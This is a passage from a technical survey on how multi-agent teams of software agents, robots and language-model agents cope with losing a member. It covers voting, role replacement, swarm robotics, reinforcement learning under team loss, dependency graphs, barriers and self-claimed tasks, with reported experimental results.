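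Voting was much better than the weakest model but not clearly better than the best model alone. It corrected 36 of the 37 failures by individual models. Qwen's 30 failures came from three substances, so it must have failed on those every time. A vote among three copies of Qwen would probably have failed on them too.

The vote failed only once, after an error from Gemini's service left two models. The rule then required both to agree. Qwen omitted one of the warnings for acetone, so the system dropped that warning even though GPT-5-mini had reported it. A spare agent in Gemini's place might have restored the majority.

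Tunctürk and colleagues also calculated the vote's chance of failure if some failures had a common cause that made all three models fail. Using only the models' separate results, they estimated 3.6–6.2% with no common cause and 3.6–7.2% if every failure of the best model had a common cause. The effect is small because the best model almost never failed, so all three could rarely fail together.

Common causes of failure matter more when the agents are equally good. If three agents each fail independently 10% of the time, two or more fail together 2.8% of the time. If all three share half of each agent's failures, this rises to 5.8%.

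The software that counts the votes can also fail. If it failed on 5% of requests, the system's chance of failure would be 8.3–10.8%, about the same as Gemini's alone. If it failed on 10%, the system's chance of failure would be 13.1–15.5%, and Gemini alone would be more reliable.

### Helicopter teams that notice a missing role

A team without idle spares may still have a member that can change jobs. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes teams of software pilots built for a military training simulator. In one type of mission, up to eight attack helicopters flew to a holding point, then one or two scouts flew ahead to inspect the battle position while the rest waited.

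The first version relied on coordination rules written for specific situations, and it broke down whenever something unforeseen happened. One company waited indefinitely for a report from a scout that had crashed into a hillside. In another run, every helicopter except the scout was lost before the holding point. The scout still inspected the battle position, then waited for the lost helicopters. A third company waited because its orders hadn't assigned anyone to scout.

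Adding a rule after each breakdown didn't solve the problem, because new breakdowns kept occurring. The pilots' programs also recorded only what each pilot was doing, without representing waiting and scouting as parts of one team task.

Tambe's replacement, STEAM, gives each pilot an explicit record of the team's tasks and commitments. A pilot that finds a shared task is finished, impossible or no longer relevant has to make sure its teammates know before the team drops it. The developers specify how the roles in each task combine. Some tasks need all their roles, for example both scouting and waiting to advance, while others need only one of several. Some roles depend on another, as when a formation follows its lead helicopter.

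When a pilot learns that a teammate can no longer do its part, it can use these rules to work out whether the task has become impossible. If one missing role is the cause, the team looks for a replacement:

1. The pilots identify teammates or subteams with the necessary abilities.
2. They rule out any candidate whose current role is also critical.
3. A remaining candidate takes the role and announces the change to the whole team.
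4. It drops any old duties that conflict with the new role.

The second step prevents the team from filling one gap by opening another. If no candidate remains, the team abandons the task together.

This solved the case of the unassigned scout, since another subteam could volunteer. When the scout had crashed, STEAM couldn't provide a substitute, but it had the company fly home instead of waiting forever. Tambe reports that the teams took part in about ten simulated exercises and that expert pilots rated them favourably, but doesn't count how often a teammate replaced a lost one.

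Keeping everyone informed could have required a message at every step. STEAM therefore sends a message only if:

chance that teammates don't know × cost of acting out of step > cost of the message

Teams that ignored this rule and always communicated sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six or seven helicopters, they were too slow to run in real time on the single computer used for the test. Teams that sent almost no messages got stranded on some missions.

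STEAM also depends on agents finding out that a teammate has failed. In the helicopter simulator, pilots could infer this when a helicopter was destroyed. In simulated football, players had no such signal and often didn't recognise a teammate's failure, such as a missed pass.

*DRAMA* (2025) tested reassignment in a framework for teams whose members can join or leave. When the team shrank from five agents to three, DRAMA completed its task, but the frameworks it was compared with all failed because they couldn't reassign the departed agents' unfinished work.

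A team can sometimes replace even its coordinator. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), physical robots replaced the "brain", the robot that coordinated the others, after it failed permanently. When no replacement was available for failed members, the surviving robots reorganised and continued without them. In simulations with 65 robots, the swarm reorganised successfully in every trial, including those in which it lost the brain.

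### Robots that fail only partly

Robot swarms seem to have plenty of spares, because their members are often identical and need no central controller. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), tested whether this makes them reliable. Ten small robots had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon, although none of them could sense its direction. Robots that could see the beacon kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots whose view was blocked by others. This difference slowly moved the group forward, provided it had at least five robots.

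If failed robots had no effect on the others, the swarm would only need enough working robots, as in the ten-out-of-twelve case. A swarm of ten would then have an 84% chance of still having at least five working robots after four hours, assuming an average of eight hours between failures, a figure from an earlier study of other robots. But the kind of failure made a large difference. A dead robot was only an obstacle, while a robot with failed motors and working signals kept attracting its neighbours and held the swarm back.

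The researchers measured how long the swarm took to leave the failed robots behind, with ten runs for each case:

| Failure | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| No slowing effect (baseline) | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 seconds |

When two robots had lost only their motors, the swarm reached the beacon in just six of the ten runs. In some of those six, it left as many as three healthy robots behind with the failed ones.

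Bjerknes and Winfield used these results to model larger swarms. They assumed that a swarm can recover if at most 10% of its robots fail before it gets clear. A larger swarm also takes longer to get clear, because it is wider and moves more slowly. In the model, the time is proportional to the number of robots, N, at 87.9 seconds per robot. With one failure per robot every eight hours, or 28,800 seconds, the expected number of failures in that time is roughly:

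N × 87.9N / 28,800 = 0.00305N²

The swarm can tolerate the failure of only 10% of its robots, and a swarm of more than about 33 loses more than that on average. The researchers' full calculation puts the reliability of a 40-robot swarm at only 50%. If each robot failed once every 24 hours instead of every eight, the largest swarm with 90% reliability would grow from 20 robots to 70.

The model's exact limits are uncertain because the experiments used only ten robots and the calculation assumes the worst kind of failure throughout. But the experiments show that identical robots are not automatically useful spares. Likewise, if a language-model agent got stuck while its helper program kept sending heartbeats, the harness wouldn't call a spare.

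Switching off a faulty robot can stop it from holding the others back. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) points out that this doesn't restore the lost capacity, which matters if the task needs a minimum number of working robots for a long time. It also notes that gradual wear is a common cause of failure, so a team might be able to bring in a spare before a worn robot stops.

### Training teams to continue without a member

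Agents can also learn to adapt to a loss through reinforcement learning, in which they improve by trial and error, guided by rewards. Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, trained simulated drones to collect data from sensors on the ground. The team size varied from one to eight drones between missions, and each drone's input marked which teammates were present so that it didn't treat an empty slot as a real drone.

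The researchers then permanently removed drones at random during missions. A policy trained without these losses succeeded in 99.6% of missions and took about 31 seconds on average, whether or not drones failed. Training with failures did not consistently improve results. A five-drone team that loses a member becomes a four-drone team, and this policy had already been trained on teams of four.

A policy trained only with teams of five drones did much worse as failures became more common. The policy trained with varying team sizes kept a high success rate even when all but one of the drones failed almost immediately. The task was loosely coupled, since one drone could finish it alone. Without failures, a single drone took 119 seconds on average and a team of eight took 25, so extra drones mainly saved time. The survivors knew of every loss immediately, and each result came from a single training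 run.

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied battles in StarCraft II, where units need to coordinate closely. During training, the researchers repeatedly split the team into two random groups, hid the groups from each other and sometimes replaced one group's actions with ones that disrupted coordination. They then disabled one random unit and tested the team. It won 88.4% of battles in an eight-unit scenario and 88.7% in a scenario with a medical unit. Teams trained with most of the other methods did much worse.

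The team had learned behaviour that could compensate for a missing teammate. When one unit became vulnerable, a healthier one moved forward to hold the line. When the medical unit was driven away, injured units went to it for treatment before returning to the fight.

Making agents fail during training can help a team if the failures happen at the right moments. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, trained a separate program to choose which agent would malfunction and when, so as to do the most damage. The program was penalized for each malfunction, which discouraged it from causing them constantly. Teams trained this way did better than teams trained with randomly timed malfunctions.

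In StarCraft tests with malfunctions, the method raised the final score of a standard learning algorithm by 115% for teams of three but by only 9% for teams of eight. Small teams had more to gain because they have fewer members to compensate for a fault. However, the study tested only temporary malfunctions, not permanent losses. That difference and the deliberate timing may explain why training with failures helped here but not with the drones.

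Losing a teammate can also distort what the survivors learn. Suppose a slow robot replaces a fast one and the team's reward falls. A standard algorithm may penalise the remaining robots for actions that were perfectly good. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divide the predicted reward into four parts:

predicted reward = situation + actions + change of members + interaction

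The "interaction" part covers actions that are especially useful because of the change, such as moving to cover the fast robot's area. The algorithm leaves out the effect of the change when evaluating the agents, but still rewards them for adapting to it. In a controlled test, this raised the average score from 319 to 341. Giving the standard algorithm information about the change alone made almost no difference.

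The method assumes that the agents' latest actions didn't cause the change. In the laser game described earlier, an agent can kill a teammate by stepping out of a beam. If the algorithm treated that death as an outside event, it wouldn't count the death against the agent, which needs to learn not to step out.

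## Loosening the coupling between agents

Spares and role changes fill the gap that a lost agent leaves. A team can also arrange its work so that losing an agent stops fewer of the others. Several changes help, though each has a drawback: the team can wait only for the agents that a step needs, drop lost agents from the synchronization barrier, allow a window of time for joint action instead of a single moment, or let agents claim unfinished work.

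### Waiting only for the agents a step needs

Suppose the ten agents in the example team work in five pairs, and after each step only the two partners need each other's results. With the random step times used earlier, which average one minute, a pair's step takes 1.5 minutes on average, compared with 2.93 minutes when all ten wait for each other. Over 100 steps, the slowest pair needs about 2.7 hours, while a team that waits for all ten agents at every step needs nearly five. If one agent crashes, its partner has to wait, but the other eight carry on.

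In exchange, the developers need an accurate list of who depends on whom. A team-wide barrier gives some protection even against unlisted dependencies, such as the one missing from the first plan for the Django job. Without the barrier, the team also loses a convenient time to take checkpoints, so it needs something like Chandy and Lamport's markers.

### How SyncPlan handles waits and outdated plans

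SyncPlan, the system from You and colleagues for playing team games, makes each player wait only for what its next step needs:

1. A language model called the coordinator reads the state of the game and writes a list of actions for every player in a single call. The list can include two kinds of wait. One ends when a certain teammate starts or finishes a certain step, and the other ends when something in the game reaches a certain state, such as a pot being full.
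2. Ordinary software works through the lists. When a player starts waiting for a teammate, the software draws an arrow from the player to the teammate. If the new arrow would close a circle, meaning a deadlock, the coordinator writes a new plan.
3. In every frame, a small neural network estimates whether the plan is out of date. It looks at the characters and objects involved in the remaining steps, their current state, and how they have changed over the last three frames. If the estimated probability is above 70%, the coordinator writes a new plan.

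In validation tests, this network caught 99% of the outdated plans, but about 27% of its alarms were false.

You and colleagues tested SyncPlan on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In some games, they disrupted the plan by making a player drop an item, scattering the contents of the pot or moving a player across the kitchen. The table shows the share of games in which the players completed the task:

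| Game | SyncPlan | Best other language-model system | Best player without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruptions | 96.1% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Disruptions, "Coordination" kitchen | 93.0% | 71.5% | 88.7% |
| Disruptions, "Ring" kitchen | 88.3% | 76.0% | 96.2% |
| Disruptions, "Symmetric" kitchen | 100% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

SyncPlan was also much faster than the other language-model systems. Without disruptions, it took an average of 4.9 seconds to run, compared with 38 minutes for DPT-Agent, the next-best of those systems. The players without a language model took about a second or less.

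The second test was Honor of Kings, a battle game with five players on each side, in which SyncPlan directed up to five heroes to eliminate a chosen enemy. With a coordinator trained for the game, SyncPlan succeeded in 86.3% of attempts, compared with 68.7% for DPT-Agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash and 71.4% using DeepSeek-R1. With the same two off-the-shelf models, SyncPlan scored 72.1% and 74.4%, so most of its lead came from training rather than from the explicit waits.

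Knowing when to replan also mattered. Without the network that detects outdated plans, the success rate in Honor of Kings fell from 86.3% to 71.4%. Replanning at fixed intervals achieved at most 77.1%. In a smaller comparison in a disrupted Overcooked kitchen, replanning at fixed intervals cut the success rate from 94.1% to 23.5%, because the new plans kept interrupting half-finished ones.

### If the awaited agent vanishes

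None of these disruptions removed a player. You et al. mention that allies disconnect in real games, but they didn't test this. We can still work out from their rules what would probably happen.

Suppose hero A has to reach a tower, B is waiting for A to arrive, and C is waiting for B. A's controller then loses its connection, and A stands still in a safe place. The deadlock check looks for a circle of agents waiting for each other, but there is none because A isn't waiting for anyone. The same is true when any teammate crashes.

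The neural network would probably miss the problem too. For Honor of Kings, the researchers trained it on examples in which an ally lost health or an enemy moved closer. If A had died, the network might well have raised an alarm, but a healthy hero standing still looks nothing like those examples. B and C would wait until the attempt ended. B might also be waiting for an object that A was supposed to deliver, but the software draws no arrow for that kind of wait, so the graph wouldn't show that B depends on A.

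A harness could use the same graph to find the missing agent. If each agent waits for at most one other, following the arrows from any waiting agent leads either into a circle, which means deadlock, or to an agent that isn't waiting. That agent is holding up every agent behind it, and the harness can check whether it is still sending heartbeats and making progress. Every wait, including waits for objects, also needs a time limit.

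The coordinator then needs information that A is gone. If its input showed only a healthy hero standing still, its new plan might send A to the tower again.

### Robots that keep an order instead of a timetable

When robots share a floor, a planner typically gives each one a position for every time step so that no two collide, but real robots run early or late. The robots could all wait for each other after every move, but *Should I Replan?* (2026) notes that this makes the whole run take longer.

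A common alternative is an action dependency graph, which keeps the planned order but not the planned times. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) describes this family of methods as the most widely adopted in real deployments. Each move is a point in the graph, and arrows between points show which moves must come first. Some arrows keep each robot's own moves in order. Others link the moves of different robots, so that a robot may enter a place only after the robot scheduled to be there earlier has left. The robots report each move they finish, and the software releases a move once every move it depends on is complete.

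Suppose robot A is scheduled to cross a junction before robot B, while C works in another aisle. If A is 40 seconds late, B waits at the junction until A has crossed, and C continues without delay. If the robots moved in lockstep, C would lose 40 seconds too.

*A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) gives two conditions that guarantee the robots stay safe however long any of them is delayed, "as long as the delay is finite". The original plan must have no conflicts, and it must never let one robot enter a place in the same time step as another leaves it.

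This caution takes some time. *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* (2024) used the method with eight real robots and accepted slight delays to avoid collisions. However, Dunkel (2024) proved in *Streamlining the Action Dependency Graph Framework* that the waits in the original timetable are generally redundant once the graph enforces the order, and showed that removing them can speed up real robots.

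A robot that breaks down for good has an infinite delay, so the guarantee no longer helps. The robots still won't collide, but any robot that depends on the broken one will wait forever, and so will the robots behind it. What the team can do depends on where the robot stopped:

- If A broke down before reaching the junction, the junction is empty, but B still can't enter because A was due there first. Changing the order would free B. *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020) describes a graph that can switch the order in this way after delays.
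- If A broke down in the junction, no change of order helps. B needs a new route, or someone has to move A.

In both cases, the software first has to detect that A won't move again. It can't do this from the graph alone, which doesn't distinguish a broken robot from a late one.

### Dropping lost agents from the barrier

A team can also keep a barrier without waiting for agents that are gone. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) used such a barrier in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* for teams playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Each agent played its own copy of the game and shared its findings through common files.

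On each level, an agent may take five times as many actions as a human typically needs, and the barrier comes after each half of that allowance. If humans need 20 actions, each agent gets 100, and an agent that has used 50 must wait for its slowest teammate to catch up. While waiting, it can still study the game and exchange notes.

The barrier ignores agents that have finished the game, lost it or run out of actions. It also drops any agent that has been inactive for longer than a set time, so a crashed agent would hold up the others only until that timeout.

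The team can tolerate this because its members are interchangeable. It succeeds if any one agent completes the game, and any notes a lost agent shared remain available. Teams of five completed 8.0% of games, compared with 4.6% for teams of three and 2.2% for the best of five agents that couldn't communicate. If a team of five lost two members early on, we would expect it to do worse but not necessarily to fail. The researchers didn't test such a loss or measure the barrier's effect separately from that of communication.

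When agents do different tasks, dropping one means accepting a result without its contribution. If the example team could finish its four-hour job with any eight of its ten agents, its chance of finishing without a restart would rise from 13.5% to 73%. But the developers would have to decide in advance that eight agents are enough, and what the team should do if only seven are left.

The agents also have to agree on which agents are still on the team. If each kept its own list, A might move on without D while B was still waiting for D. A single list in the harness avoids this. An agent that was only slow may return after the harness has dropped it. It should catch up before rejoining, or the barrier will make the other agents wait for it again.

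Other systems keep every member but have fewer barriers, as DiLoCo does in AI training.

### Allowing a window of time

Joint actions are easier when agents can contribute at different times. Suppose the four miners each react to an agreed signal after a random delay, exponentially distributed with a mean of two seconds. The chance that all four strike within one second of the signal is 2%. It rises to 71% if they have five seconds and 97% if they have ten.

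A window also leaves time for recovery. The robots at the goods lift needed 12 seconds to replace a failed teammate, so they would have loaded the crate if the doors had stayed open for 15 seconds instead of 10. But if nobody replaces the missing agent, a longer window only postpones the failure.

ALEM, the test world from Tessera and colleagues, covers the whole range from distant dependence to simultaneous action:

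| Time between the two actions | Example |
|---|---|
| Long | One agent gathers wood for a pickaxe, which lets another mine stone much later |
| Short (a "handover") | One agent starts on a block, and another has to finish it within a few steps |
| None ("synchronous") | Two or three agents act on the same block in the same step |

Agents have 9 to 17 steps to complete a handover on the easiest of the three settings and 3 to 6 on the hardest. If nobody finishes in time, the site resets and the first agent gets its materials back, so the team can recover by trying again, having lost only time. Outside a game, however, a half-finished job may block a machine or spoil the materials.

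Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models, each in a team of three copies of itself: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, three Gemma 4 models, two Llama 3 models and six Qwen models. Handovers were easier for the models than strictly synchronous tasks, in which agents have to choose a target, stand on different sides of it and act at the same moment. On the synchronous tasks that give no reward for acting alone, Gemini earned 18% of the available reward, and the next-best models earned 9%.

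Skill at individual tasks did not ensure good coordination. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 had the second-highest score for ordinary tasks, 11.8% of the maximum, but scored only 4.2% for coordination. Gemini scored 17.5% for coordination, about the same as agents trained on the game for a billion steps.

The effect of the window's length is hard to separate from other changes, because the harder settings shorten the window but also require all three agents more often and make non-specialists less reliable. A scripted team with full knowledge of the game scored 36.5% for coordination on the easiest setting and 17.0% on the hardest. The language models averaged about 7% on all three settings, probably because most coordinated too poorly for the difficulty to make much difference.

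ALEM measures coordination, but the researchers never removed an agent to see how the others would cope. Teammates can revive an agent that has run out of health, and the game continues until all three agents are dead. If one were missing, a task that needs all three would be impossible until it returned.

Two of the other experiments are still relevant to lost agents. When the researchers stopped agents from sending messages on the hardest setting, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% and the largest Gemma model's fell from 8.8% to 3.8%. Agents that can still act but can't communicate are therefore much less useful for joint work. The researchers also found that all six teams that mixed different models coordinated worse than the same models did in single-model teams, by 3.3 percentage points on average, though six teams are too few to show how general this is. A spare agent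 that runs on a different model may survive an outage that disables the others, but it may also be a worse partner.

### Letting agents claim unfinished work

If each task has a fixed owner, the loss of that owner leaves the task undone until someone reassigns it. Agents that choose their own tasks can take over unfinished ones without waiting for an orchestrator. Mieczkowski and colleagues compared the two arrangements in their coding teams, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. The agents wrote a mathematics library, analysed data or produced code for an image. These are the medians:

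| | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents choose their own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |

When agents could choose their own tasks, faster ones took on work that slower ones hadn't reached, and the lag nearly halved. But the typical team became slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' finished files, and started tasks before the work they depended on was ready. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without completing anything.

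Suppose a job takes one agent an hour. Taking the medians at face value, a team with assigned tasks needs 44 minutes and one that chooses its own needs 68. Even if the team with assigned tasks crashed once at a random moment and started over, it would finish in about 66 minutes on average, excluding the time to restart. For short jobs with rare crashes, always letting agents choose their own tasks is therefore a slow way to guard against crashes.

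Letting agents choose their own tasks also used more tokens. With assigned tasks, the increase in tokens over a single agent roughly matched the gain in speed. When agents chose their own tasks, the token multiple exceeded the speedup by a median of 1.17, so a team that was no faster than one agent would typically have used a little over twice as many tokens.

Better rules could avoid some of these problems. Park and colleagues had each agent claim a numbered slot by creating a folder with that number. The file system lets only one agent create each folder, so no two agents can claim the same slot. Park and colleagues also used locks to stop agents from changing a shared result at the same time. Mieczkowski and colleagues' agents had no clear protocol for dividing the work, so the study's results may overstate the problems a well-designed system would have.

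The study left the loss of an agent to future work. Having agents claim tasks helps after a crash only if the crashed agent's claims expire.

A compromise with less overhead is to assign tasks in advance and let teammates claim one only after the harness has marked its owner as lost. This keeps most of the order of fixed assignments, but it doesn't help when an agent is merely slow. For slow agents, Mieczkowski and colleagues point to a method from large-scale data processing, in which several machines do the same late task and the system accepts the first result. This works for calculations but not for actions that mustn't happen twice, such as payments.

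### Tasks that cannot be loosened

Some tasks need several agents to act at the same moment, however the software is designed. If a beam takes ten robots to lift, all ten have to lift at once. ALEM creates this requirement artificially. Diamond tools and armour, for instance, require enough agents to attempt the same item at the same forge in the same step.

Whether developers can loosen the coupling in a task depends largely on whether one agent's contribution lasts until the others arrive. An agent can finish a half-built shelter that another agent left, but a robot helping to lift a beam contributes nothing once it lets go. Sometimes extra equipment can make a contribution last. If the robots can rest one end of the beam on a stand, they can raise the two ends at different times, and each lift needs fewer robots.

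Where that isn't possible, the team can keep the tightly coupled part short. If the example team needs all ten agents together for only ten minutes instead of four hours, its chance of getting through that part without a crash rises from 13.5% to 92%. During the rest of the job, losing one agent needn't stop the others.

The team should also check that everyone is ready before it commits. In one ALEM game, a Gemini agent assigned each team member a side of a tree to stand on and told them to wait, saying "we will 'Do' together when everyone is ready". If an agent fails before the team commits, the others lose only the time spent waiting for it or finding a replacement.

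A failure during the lift is more dangerous, because the other robots may drop the beam. The safest protection is to have more robots lifting than the beam requires. If ten robots can carry the beam and eleven are lifting it, one can fail safely, provided the others can take up the extra weight immediately.
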